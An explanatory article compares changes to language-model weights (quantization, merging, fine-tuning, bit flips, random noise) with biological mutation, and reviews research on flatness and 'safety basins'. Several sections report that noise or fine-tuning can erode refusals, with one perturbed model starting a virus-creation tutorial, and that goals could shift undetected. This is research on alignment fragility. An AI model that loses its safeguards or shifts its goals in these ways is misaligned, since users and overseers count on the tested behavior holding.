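# How model behavior changes when the weights change: noise, quantization, merging and fine-tuning as mutations

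## Model weights, copying errors and mutational robustness

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from its weights, a long list of numbers set automatically during training. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have billions of weights. People often round these numbers to save memory, average them with another model's weights, or train them a little further. Each change produces a model that is similar but not identical to the old one. Genes change in a similar way, through occasional errors as they pass from parent to offspring. Biologists call an organism mutationally robust when most small changes to its genes leave it working as before. Whether trained networks are robust in this sense matters in practice because developers usually test one set of weights while many users run an altered version.

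### How weights produce behavior

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection. In a language model, the incoming numbers encode a piece of text, and the last layer produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model produces answers, refusals and computer code by repeating this same calculation.

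Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) define it as a score for the gap between the network's output and the correct one, typically zero when the two match and positive otherwise. A training program calculates which small adjustment to each weight would lower the loss, makes the adjustments, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

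In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the examples are vast amounts of varied text and the loss measures how badly the network predicts what comes next. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Alignment training then aims to make the model behave as people want, such as by following instructions and refusing to help with crimes. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward outputs that fit human preferences and penalize those that do not. Alignment training adjusts the same weights that pre-training set. A model file does not store refusals or values in a separate, protected place, so a disturbance of the weights can affect them as easily as it affects grammar.

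### Exact and inexact copies

Copying a model file normally introduces no errors. The software computes a checksum for both the original and the copy. This is a short number that depends on every bit of the file, so a mismatch reveals a bad copy. A lineage, or chain of copies each made from the one before, could be a thousand copies long and end with exactly the weights it began with.

Mutations arise in other ways. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values so that it takes up fewer bits, which introduces a rounding error. Merging combines models by arithmetic on their weights, usually a weighted average. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, either by changing all the weights or by learning an adapter, a small set of changes that developers add to a frozen model. Very rarely, a fault in a chip or storage device flips a bit, turning a 0 into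 a 1 or the reverse. Any change to the weights is called a perturbation.

Exact and inexact copying can occur within the same file. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) deals with a format that stores each weight as a 4-bit code, along with scale factors shared by groups of weights. Adding an adapter to such a model at full precision and then rounding everything again changed 7.4 to 8.0% of the bytes that hold the codes. The paper's alternative method changes only the scale factors and copies the codes verbatim, so the choice of rounding rule cannot affect them.

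Published models often go through several inexact steps in a row. *Pramana* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on a school of Indian logic, trained adapters, added them to the base model's weights, and quantized the result so that people could run it on their own machines. The quantized version is two alterations away from the base model. Models derived from other models are common enough that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) formally defines a derived model as one that takes another model's weights and adds training, quantization or merging.

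Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relations across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One family tree starts from an IBM model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen direct children, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Some other lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

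Hardware faults are the rarest source of change and, because they strike at random, the closest to a biological mutation. Huang, Di and Li (*Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026) simulated them in three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights. In each trial, they flipped one random bit while the model worked on one question from one of 13 question sets. When the flip hit a stored weight, accuracy averaged over the three models fell by less than 2 percentage points on every multiple-choice task and by as much as 5 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Because each trial paired one flip with one question, a 5-point fall means that, on balance, one flip in twenty turned a right answer into a wrong one.

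That average conceals very unequal flips. A computer stores a 16-bit weight as a sign, an exponent that fixes its order of magnitude, and a fraction. Flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply the number by 65,536. In one of the three models this particular flip cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to about 63%, while flips at any other position left it above 80%. (Here the researchers corrupted intermediate results of the calculation, and not the stored weights, but the number format is the same.)

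Many memory chips automatically repair single flipped bits. A flip that escapes repair disappears when the operator reloads the model from disk, so later versions of the model inherit it only if someone saves the damaged weights. Faults during training are more likely to persist. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected errors into the matrix multiplications of a training run. Some errors caused only brief spikes in the loss, but others had a lasting effect on how the weights developed.

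### Genotype, phenotype and the definition of robustness

In biology the genotype is the genetic sequence and the phenotype is what the sequence produces: a body, a behavior or, for a single molecule, a folded shape. Fitness is a number for how well the phenotype performs. Two genotypes are neighbors if a single mutation turns one into the other. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, a paper on software for analyzing such data, give definitions that carry over easily to other systems. Let f(g) be the fitness of genotype g, and let σ be a tolerance, which experimenters often set from the scatter between repeated measurements. A mutation from g to a neighbor g′ is neutral if

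|f(g′) − f(g)| < σ.

The mutational robustness of g is the share of its neighbors that pass this test:

R(g) = (number of neutral neighbors of g) / (number of all neighbors of g).

Take a toy genotype of ten positions, each holding a 0 or a 1. It has exactly ten neighbors, one for each position that could flip. Suppose its own fitness is 1.00 and its neighbors have these values:

| Flipped position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
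|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the first seven mutations are neutral, so R = 7/10 = 0.7. The flip at position 5 counts as neutral although it slightly improves fitness. With a tolerance of 0.015, only the first three mutations are neutral, and R drops to 0.3. A value of R therefore means little unless the tolerance is reported with it. R also doesn't reflect how harmful the other mutations are. The mutation at position 10 is lethal, but it lowers R by the same amount as the one at position 8.

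Real molecules can be quite robust. Huang, Zhou and Li report that, for RNA sequences of twelve letters, an average of 46.5% of one-letter changes leave the folded shape unchanged. The figure is only about 10% in a simplified model of protein folding with 25 units. The RNA figure is well above chance. *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness* (2015) uses a baseline in which shapes are assigned to sequences at random, so a shape's robustness equals the share of all sequences that fold into it. Only 14.6% of the twelve-letter sequences fold at all, so random assignment could not give any shape a robustness above 14.6%. Sequences with the same shape must therefore cluster together.

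Clusters of this kind form neutral networks. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, describe a neutral network as a connected set of genotypes in which each can reach every other by single mutations without fitness ever leaving the tolerated range, which they set at 5%. A lineage can wander a long way along such a network while its phenotype stays put. Not all genotypes with the same phenotype need belong to one network, however. *Robustness and Stability of Spin Glass Ground States to Perturbed Interactions* (2020) notes that the full set sometimes splits into parts that no chain of neutral mutations connects. (When mutations are frequent, selection can even favor a robust genotype over a fitter but more fragile one, an effect known as survival of the flattest.)

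Applying the formula for R along a long lineage can hide accumulated losses, because it compares a genotype only with its immediate neighbor. Whitacre and Bender instead compare every genotype in the network with one fixed standard. Under the formula for R, ten successive mutations could each cause a loss of 0.04 and count as neutral at a tolerance of 0.05, yet together cause a loss of 0.4 that only a comparison with the original would reveal.

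### Where the analogy holds

A neural network's weights are analogous to a genotype, and its behavior to a phenotype. Zhang and colleagues use the biological term "neutral space" for the set of all weights with which a network makes no errors on its training examples.

The strongest similarity between model weights and genomes is that many different sets of weights give the same behavior. Some of this redundancy is exact. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, surveys the changes to weights that leave a network's function unchanged. The simplest is to swap two neurons in the same layer along with all their connections. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800.

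Rescaling is a second exact symmetry, and it is continuous. It works for neurons that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If such a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. If the incoming weight is doubled and the outgoing weight is halved, 5 becomes 20 and then 30 again. Unlike reordering, which works for any function a neuron may use, rescaling fails for some, such as the sigmoid.

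This redundancy does not by itself make a network robust. Robustness depends on nearby points in weight space, where each point is one possible list of weights, and the reordered versions of a network mostly lie too far apart for rounding error to move a model from one to another. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) does connect redundancy to robustness, describing flat valleys of weights that share a function. But a valley that is flat in many directions can still be steep in others, and a random perturbation has some component in every direction. How well a network tolerates small changes therefore has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the number of its symmetries.

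### Where it strains

Weights vary continuously, and so a network has no natural list of neighbors. A bit flip comes closest to supplying one, since a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single flips. For every other kind of perturbation, R has to become a probability:

R(w) = probability that |f(w + δ) − f(w)| < σ,

where w is the list of weights, f a measure of behavior that varies smoothly with the weights, and δ a perturbation of a stated size and kind. The size is essential. Any network looks perfectly robust if the perturbation is small enough, and how quickly this stops being true as δ grows depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

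The most common changes are not random either. Fine-tuning moves the weights in whichever direction lowers a new loss. A random perturbation spreads over all directions, so its typical component along any one of them is its total length divided by the square root of the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, that square root is about 84,000. If a behavior depended on a single direction, random noise would have to be about 84,000 times longer than a step along that direction to shift the behavior as much. Real behaviors surely depend on more than one direction, but the example shows why a network could be robust to noise and still change readily under training.

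The family trees of models on Hugging Face also show directed change. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, as if all had moved the same way. Random mutation would have left each model closer to its parent than to its siblings. They compared descriptive tags, such as license, language and task, rather than weights, so the finding concerns what developers choose to make. They also liken merging to sexual reproduction, since a merged model has two or more parents. Merging is directed too, because it moves a model toward another one that already works.

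The hardest question is what counts as function. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (2018) stresses that in biology one genotype can yield several phenotypes, depending on the environment. A language model's environment is its prompt, and the same weights may solve an equation, decline a request or flatter a user. Researchers who measure f may mean a score on a test of knowledge, the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests, or the goals it pursues over a long task. Each has its own R, and a high R for one does not guarantee a high R for another. Even if 90% of perturbations leave test scores unchanged, every one of them could still change the refusal rate. If 90% leave test scores unchanged and 90% leave the refusal rate unchanged, the share that leave both unchanged could be as low as 80%.

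There is evidence of such differences. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that the same kind of fault caused larger losses in programming than in multiple-choice questions. It also found that one model under fault sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which might not show up in a count of correct answers. Faults made little measurable difference on two multilingual tests where the models had already scored poorly, which Huang, Di and Li attribute to the weak starting scores rather than to resilience. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews studies in which further training weakened a model's safeguards, in some cases even when the training data were harmless. Goals are harder to assess than any of these because researchers have to infer them from behavior, and a goal that matters only in rare situations could change without affecting any score that developers routinely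 check.

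## What flatness means and how it is measured

How much a perturbation harms a network depends on the perturbation's size and direction and on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. A region of weight space is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from their trained values, and sharp if it rises quickly. Most research on flatness is about whether it explains why networks do well on unseen data. Mutational robustness depends more simply on how much noise the weights tolerate, which follows almost directly from the curvature of the loss.

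### The quadratic approximation

Let w be the trained weights, d a small displacement and L the loss. Taylor's theorem gives

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the loss rises by ½ dᵀHd. With a single weight, this is half the curvature times the squared displacement, so doubling the displacement quadruples the increase in loss.

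Training rarely stops at an exact minimum, and the training loss may not be what a user cares about. Comparing the altered model with the original avoids both problems. For any prompt, each model assigns probabilities to the possible responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, in units called nats. It is zero when d is zero and never negative, so its slope at the original weights is zero wherever training stopped. For small displacements the average divergence is

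½ dᵀFd,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, one samples responses from the model, takes the gradient of each response's log-probability, multiplies that gradient by its own transpose, and averages. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define a separate F for each skill, using the prompts that call on it. A model could therefore be flat for arithmetic and sharp for refusing dangerous requests.

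An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a toy case with three identical training inputs, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the average slope is then zero because the slopes for the individual examples cancel. A small change still raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others, in proportion to the size of the change. An earlier robustness guarantee did not account for these effects. In Opazo's example, shrinking an input by 1% raised the loss by more than 210 times what the guarantee allowed.

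### Random steps and steep steps

For a model with n weights, the matrix F has n perpendicular principal directions, with curvatures λ₁, …, λₙ (its eigenvalues). A step of length h along direction i causes damage of ½h²λᵢ, so the most damaging step of that length causes damage of ½h²λ_max.

For a random step, write d = hu, where u is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction. The squared components of u along the n principal directions add up to 1. By symmetry they are equal on average, so each averages 1/n. The average cost is therefore

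½h²(λ₁ + … + λₙ)/n = h²Tr(F)/2n,

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures.

Take a network with a million weights in which 100 directions have curvature 100 and the rest are perfectly flat. The trace is 10,000. A random step of length 1 costs 10,000/2,000,000 = 0.005 on average, while a step of the same length along a steep direction costs 50. (A cost of 50 lies far outside the range where the approximation holds, but the ratio of 10,000 is the same for shorter steps. At length 0.1 the costs are 0.00005 and 0.5.)

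The increase in loss depends little on which random direction the step takes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives a formula for how much curvature varies between random directions. In this example, it implies that the increase in loss has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0007. With a tolerance of 0.01, the network's mutational robustness to random steps of length 1 is therefore almost exactly 1. But a step of length 0.015 along a steep direction exceeds that tolerance.

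Real networks resemble the example in that a few large curvatures usually dominate and most directions are nearly flat, as Springer and colleagues note. Their theory is that the path of ordinary fine-tuning bends toward the steep directions on which safety depends.

### The claim that flat minima generalize

A network generalizes if it performs well on data it was not trained on. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima should generalize better because they are simpler. At a flat minimum, a few digits per weight are enough to keep the loss low, so the network has a short description. A short description that fits the data is more likely to capture a real pattern than a long one. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they also argued that a minimum needs to be equally flat for every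 weight, since overall flatness does not guarantee a short description.

Training programs usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Nitish Keskar and colleagues later associated large batches with sharper minima and worse performance on new data. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found a similar pattern in their own networks. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), published in 2021, favors flat minima during training. It looks near the current weights for the point with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. It often improves accuracy on image tasks.

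The main objection, raised by Laurent Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights changes the sharpness but not the function. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes the same function as one with weights of 20 and 0.3. If the input is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and both neurons fit the data exactly, then the trace of the Hessian is the sum of the two squared weights, which is 13 for the first neuron and 400.09 for the second. The second neuron is about 31 times as sharp, even though both generalize identically, and more extreme rescaling can raise that factor without limit.

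This objection has little force when the question is how noise of a fixed size affects the network. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight changes the first neuron's output by 0.2 and the second's by 2, so the second neuron is more fragile, as its larger trace indicates. If the errors are instead proportional to the weights, the two neurons are equally fragile, because a 1% increase in either weight of either neuron raises its output by 1%. Ordinary sharpness therefore suits noise of a fixed size, while noise that grows with the weights needs a measure that rescaling doesn't change.

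### Measures that survive rescaling

Relative flatness, one such measure, combines curvature with the size of the weights so that rescaling cancels out. In the two-weight example, multiplying the curvature for each weight by that weight squared gives 2² × 3² = 36 for the first neuron and 20² × 0.3² = 36 for the second. The Fisher–Rao norm does something similar by multiplying the slopes of the loss by the weights.

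Exact relative flatness takes a lot of computation, so some researchers use an upper bound for the last layer that is easier to compute. Opazo shows that this bound can become arbitrarily large without any change in the classifier's probabilities, because adding the same amount to every class's score changes the weights but not the probabilities. Even fixing one class's weights at zero, which is a standard convention, doubles the bound on average. Opazo fixes the problem by subtracting the average row of the last layer's weight matrix from every row before computing the bound.

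### Better models in sharper minima

Measures that are unaffected by rescaling allow a fairer test of whether flatness correlates with generalization. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained image classifiers with several methods known to improve performance on new data, including SAM, weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and augmentation, which adds rotated and cropped versions of the training images. They ran each method ten times, using the same ten sets of starting weights. The table gives averages for ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Higher numbers in the last three columns mean sharper minima.

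| Training method | Test accuracy | Loss change under small weight perturbations (scaled) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.000014 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.000034 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.000058 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.19 | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.13 | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest model was the least accurate, and the most accurate model was among the sharpest. But weight decay alone sharpened the minimum with almost no gain in accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone produced a model that was both slightly flatter and more accurate than the baseline.

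Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how precisely a network has to draw the boundaries between classes. To test this, they trained small networks to tell apart points on two concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Training on random labels also produced sharp minima, but those networks generalized poorly. A sharp minimum can therefore result from memorizing noise or from learning a fine distinction.

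Overconfidence probably explains part of the gap in the table. The baseline network classified essentially all its training images correctly, compared with about 98% for the best model, and its confidence matched its accuracy on new images much less closely. When a classifier is nearly certain of the right answer, the slope and curvature of the usual loss are both close to zero. An overfitted network can therefore look very flat on its training data.

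Fan and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained one set of networks on all 60,000 images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and another on just 60, then compared both sets using the training loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on 60 images were in larger, flatter regions, but networks of this type got only 67.5% of test images right, against 97.7% with the full collection. When the researchers held the data fixed and changed the training method, SAM and small batches gave larger regions and somewhat better accuracy, which is the usual pattern.

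Flatness therefore predicts generalization in some comparisons but not in others. Under the quadratic approximation, a flat network tolerates noise in its weights whether or not it generalizes well, provided that the measure of flatness matches the noise. But the same experiments suggest that better training can make weights less tolerant. In the image networks of Fan and colleagues, the largest random perturbation that kept the loss below a fixed threshold shrank as a power of the number of training examples. The fitted exponents imply that a thousand times more data cuts the size of this perturbation to about 28% of its original value on MNIST and about 10% on CIFAR-10. Fan and colleagues did not test language models.

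### Measuring volume

Another way to describe flatness is to ask how much of weight space works nearly as well as the trained weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explain that for small ε this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

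apart from a slowly varying logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It measures how fast the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and no smooth, reversible change of coordinates alters it.

For example, if a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is a² + b², the acceptable region is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is a² alone, b can take any value within the neighborhood and the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In general, a minimum that curves upward in all n directions has λ = n/2, and redundancy lowers λ.

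Exact symmetries may lower λ very little. Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for λ in a two-layer network that learns addition modulo a prime, as on a clock face. For the prime 97, each hidden neuron has 291 weights. In a typical solution, each neuron contributes 290/2 to λ rather than 291/2, because rescaling makes one direction redundant.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which also links λ to how far a model can be compressed, estimates λ by taking noisy training steps around the trained weights while gently pulling the weights back toward their trained values. It then multiplies the average rise in loss by a constant that depends on the amount of data and the noise level. In a quadratic bowl, each curved direction adds ½ to λ however steep it is, because the weights move less far in steeper directions. A loss of 100a² + 100b² therefore has the same λ as a² + b², but the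 same amount of noise in the weights raises the loss a hundred times as much.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region around a model's weights where the KL divergence from the original model stays below 0.01 nats. They move the weights in a random direction until the divergence reaches that cutoff, and record the distance. The distances from many random directions give an estimate of the volume, weighted by how likely random initialization is to produce each set of weights. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that random initialization would land in this region is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That number depends on both the size of the region and how far training has moved the weights from typical starting values, so it doesn't measure fragility. When the researchers varied the cutoff, the volume changed at about the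 rate that the quadratic approximation predicts, which supports using the approximation for a real language model.

Volume is still a poor guide to noise tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose show that how far one can move in a typical random direction before the loss rises too much depends on the average curvature, which the steepest directions dominate. The volume depends on the product of the widths in all directions, and far more of these are flat than steep. Suppose the curvature in each of the 999,900 flat directions in the earlier example fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. The volume would grow by a factor of about 10^500,000, but the average increase in loss from a random step would only fall from 0.0055 to 0.00505.

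The exponent and the volume can also rank basins differently. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples first and generalizes only much later. Cullen and colleagues describe this as a move from a basin with a higher λ to one with a lower λ. Fan and colleagues measured volume during grokking and found that it shrank steadily while test accuracy rose, which seems to conflict with a falling λ. The two groups used different networks, but both results could hold in a single network, because the tolerance ε can determine which basin is larger. A basin with V = ε² is ten times larger than one with V = 0.01ε at ε = 0.1, and ten times smaller at ε = 0.001.

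### Why training might end in flat regions

Gradient noise is a common explanation for why SGD tends to find flat minima. The estimated slope varies from one small batch to the next, and this variation is supposed to shake the weights out of narrow valleys. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simplified network with no ReLU or similar function between its layers, whose equations can be solved exactly. In this network, SGD settles where the slope varies least from batch to batch, which is the flattest solution only if the random error in the training labels is equally large for every output. If one of two outputs has errors ten times as large as the other, SGD in a deep network reaches a solution roughly ten times as sharp as the flattest available. Unequal errors also led to sharper minima in ordinary networks, including transformers,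 the type used in today's language models.

Xu and colleagues suggest that text has the same imbalance, because words such as "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs. If so, gradient noise could make language models sharper. But their theory covers only small training steps, and they leave open the possibility that large steps favor flatness again.

Redundancy is another candidate. If several parts of a network detect the same feature, damage to one of them matters less. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, compared flat and sharp networks trained on eight of the ten MNIST digits. The flat networks tolerated corrupted input images and corrupted internal features better, but they were no better at learning the two missing digits. This fits the view that flatness reflects tolerance of errors and has little to do with generalization.

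The comparison does not isolate the effect of redundancy, because the flat networks were also trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons and so directly trains the network to tolerate disruption. A network of the same width, trained without dropout and with larger batches, ended up sharp, so spare capacity alone was evidently not enough to produce flatness.

The remaining explanation is that flat minima take up more volume. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of n directions, its volume is 2ⁿ times larger, so almost any search is more likely to find it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a formula for the odds that SGD ends at one of two equally good minima rather than the other. With a million weights, the formula favors a minimum that is 1% less sharp by a factor of about 10^2,182. It assumes that curvature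 is spread evenly over all directions, which is not true of real networks.

The experimental evidence for the volume explanation is fairly good. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that training reached a larger region than the alternatives they could construct by training on more data. On two other tasks the region was sometimes smaller, which they attribute to many small regions that together take up a lot of space. But a preference for large regions mostly favors width in the many flat directions and can leave a few very steep ones. Those few are enough to make a network fragile to changes aimed along them, even if it is robust to random noise.

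### Gradient descent and evolutionary search

Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that work, without access to slopes. Kucharavy and colleagues prove that a simple version of this process approaches gradient descent in the limit. In this version, a program generates many very small random changes to the weights and keeps the best one. Over such short distances the loss surface is nearly a straight slope, so the best change is the one closest to straight downhill. As the number of candidates grows, the best change converges to the gradient step. In practice, far fewer candidates can be enough. With 20 per step, a network of 9,854 weights passed 60% accuracy on MNIST after 800 steps.

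This equivalence gives no reason to expect robustness, because curvature has almost no effect on very small steps. It starts to matter when the mutations are large. If a training method adds noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and minimizes the average loss over the noisy copies, it is approximately minimizing

L(w) + ½σ²Tr(H).

The second term is the increase in loss from a random step, as calculated earlier, with h² = nσ². Such a method penalizes sharpness directly, whereas ordinary gradient descent minimizes only L(w).

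*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the difference on a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk. The researchers trained its controller, a network of about 167,000 weights, in three ways. An evolution strategy maximized the average reward over noisy copies with σ = 0.02. A genetic algorithm mutated individual networks and kept the best performers. TRPO followed gradients without randomly perturbing the weights. All three reached about the same reward. The researchers then perturbed ten networks from each method 1,000 times and divided the median reward after perturbation by the original reward.

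The evolution strategy produced significantly more robust networks than TRPO or the genetic algorithm. TRPO's networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although nothing in TRPO's training had rewarded tolerance of random changes to the weights. The genetic algorithm came last even when its networks were tested with the smaller mutations used in its own training (σ = 0.00224), so training with mutation and selection was not enough to produce the evolution strategy's robustness.

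## Random noise added to all the weights

The most direct way to estimate a network's mutational robustness is to change every weight at random and see what still works. Researchers usually use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise because it favors no direction in weight space. They add a separate random number to each weight, drawn with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and rerun the tests. (Here σ is the size of the noise, not the tolerance in the definition of robustness.) They then scale up the same random numbers and test again, so the altered models lie on a straight line leading away from the original. Drawing new random numbers gives a different line.

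For a model with n weights, the noise has a total length of about σ√n. At σ = 0.003, the noise added to a model with 7 billion weights has a length of about 251, although each weight typically moves by 0.003.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They scaled the noise to each layer, so a level of 0.1 means the noise has one-tenth the norm of the layer's weights. They sent each altered model 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests, and counted a request as a successful attack if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

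As the noise grew, the success rate stayed close to its original value and then jumped abruptly. Peng and colleagues called the region before the jump a safety basin. They found the same shape when a second language model judged the replies and when they used a different set of harmful requests. *AsFT* (2025) formally defined the basin as the displacements, within fixed limits along two random directions, that keep the success rate below a chosen threshold. The width of a basin therefore depends on the threshold, just as R depends on the tolerance.

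Models that look equally safe can differ in how much noise they tolerate. Without noise, the four models complied with 0.2% to 2.5% of the full set of 520 AdvBench requests. Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety margin (100 minus the percentage of successful attacks) over noise levels up to 0.5. Llama 3 had the highest average and Vicuna the lowest.

How robust a refusal was also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Removing the default system prompt from an older Mistral model cut its average margin from 74 to 21.

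Some models outside the basin still wrote fluently. At a noise level of 0.25 in one direction, Llama 2 correctly calculated that a company had spent $12,000, but it also began to write a tutorial on creating viruses. At the same level in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but failed to solve the math problem. At 0.5, it produced only fragments in both directions. Phrase matching also counts fragments as successful attacks because they contain no refusal.

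### Basins for other skills

Peng and colleagues thought only safety showed this step, because Llama 2's scores in three academic subjects changed gradually with noise (and sometimes improved; see the next section). Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for other skills too. They added noise with the same σ to every weight in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model of similar size. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, school mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval and safety with AdvBench. Each answer the model writes is scored as either right or wrong or, in AdvBench, safe or unsafe.

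Qwen2.5's safety score stayed at a perfect 100% up to σ = 0.001. Its scores of 84% in mathematics and 76% on MMLU stayed the same up to 0.0015. Programming began to slip at about that point and then collapsed:

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, while the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge, so noise would make the model unsafe while it still answered most questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also found basins in three models that process images. In those models, the ability to read text in a picture survived more noise than the ability to interpret charts or refuse harmful requests.

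We can learn little about a space with 7 billion dimensions from a few random lines, so Chen and colleagues treated each random direction as a trial that succeeds if the score stays exactly the same. With 100,000 trials, about 90,250 successes are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the true success rate is above 90%. For Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench, they report that the rate exceeds 90% at σ = 0.01 and 65% at σ = 0.02. This would put the model's mutational robustness to noise of σ = 0.01 above 0.9, even with a tolerance of zero.

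However, the paper's noise levels are hard to reconcile. The programming score falls to zero at 0.006, and the raw results show a constant safety score only up to 0.001, yet the test places 90% of directions inside the safety basin at 0.01. The test's description also mentions a range of 0 to 0.003, and a later calculation based on the test uses 0.003. The paper therefore gives much better evidence that the basin exists than of how wide it is.

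### Model size and length of training

Larger models seem to tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5. The scores of the smallest, with half a billion weights, declined smoothly, without a clear basin. The basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide, measured in σ, as that of the 7-billion-weight model. Because the length of the noise also grows with √n, the larger model's weights could move about four times as far before its scores collapsed. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B.

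*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that wider layers give a large model more capacity to absorb errors. Its evidence comes from a different perturbation, in which the experimenters grouped similar weights and replaced each group's shared value with a random one, while keeping the values in the same order. Most of the damage came from shifts in a layer's overall scale and average, which built up from layer to layer.

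Studies disagree about whether longer training helps a model tolerate noise. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million weights and found that its basin widened during training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in models with 15 to 90 million weights, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. Beyond a certain point, further training made the noisy copies worse in absolute terms, although the originals kept improving.

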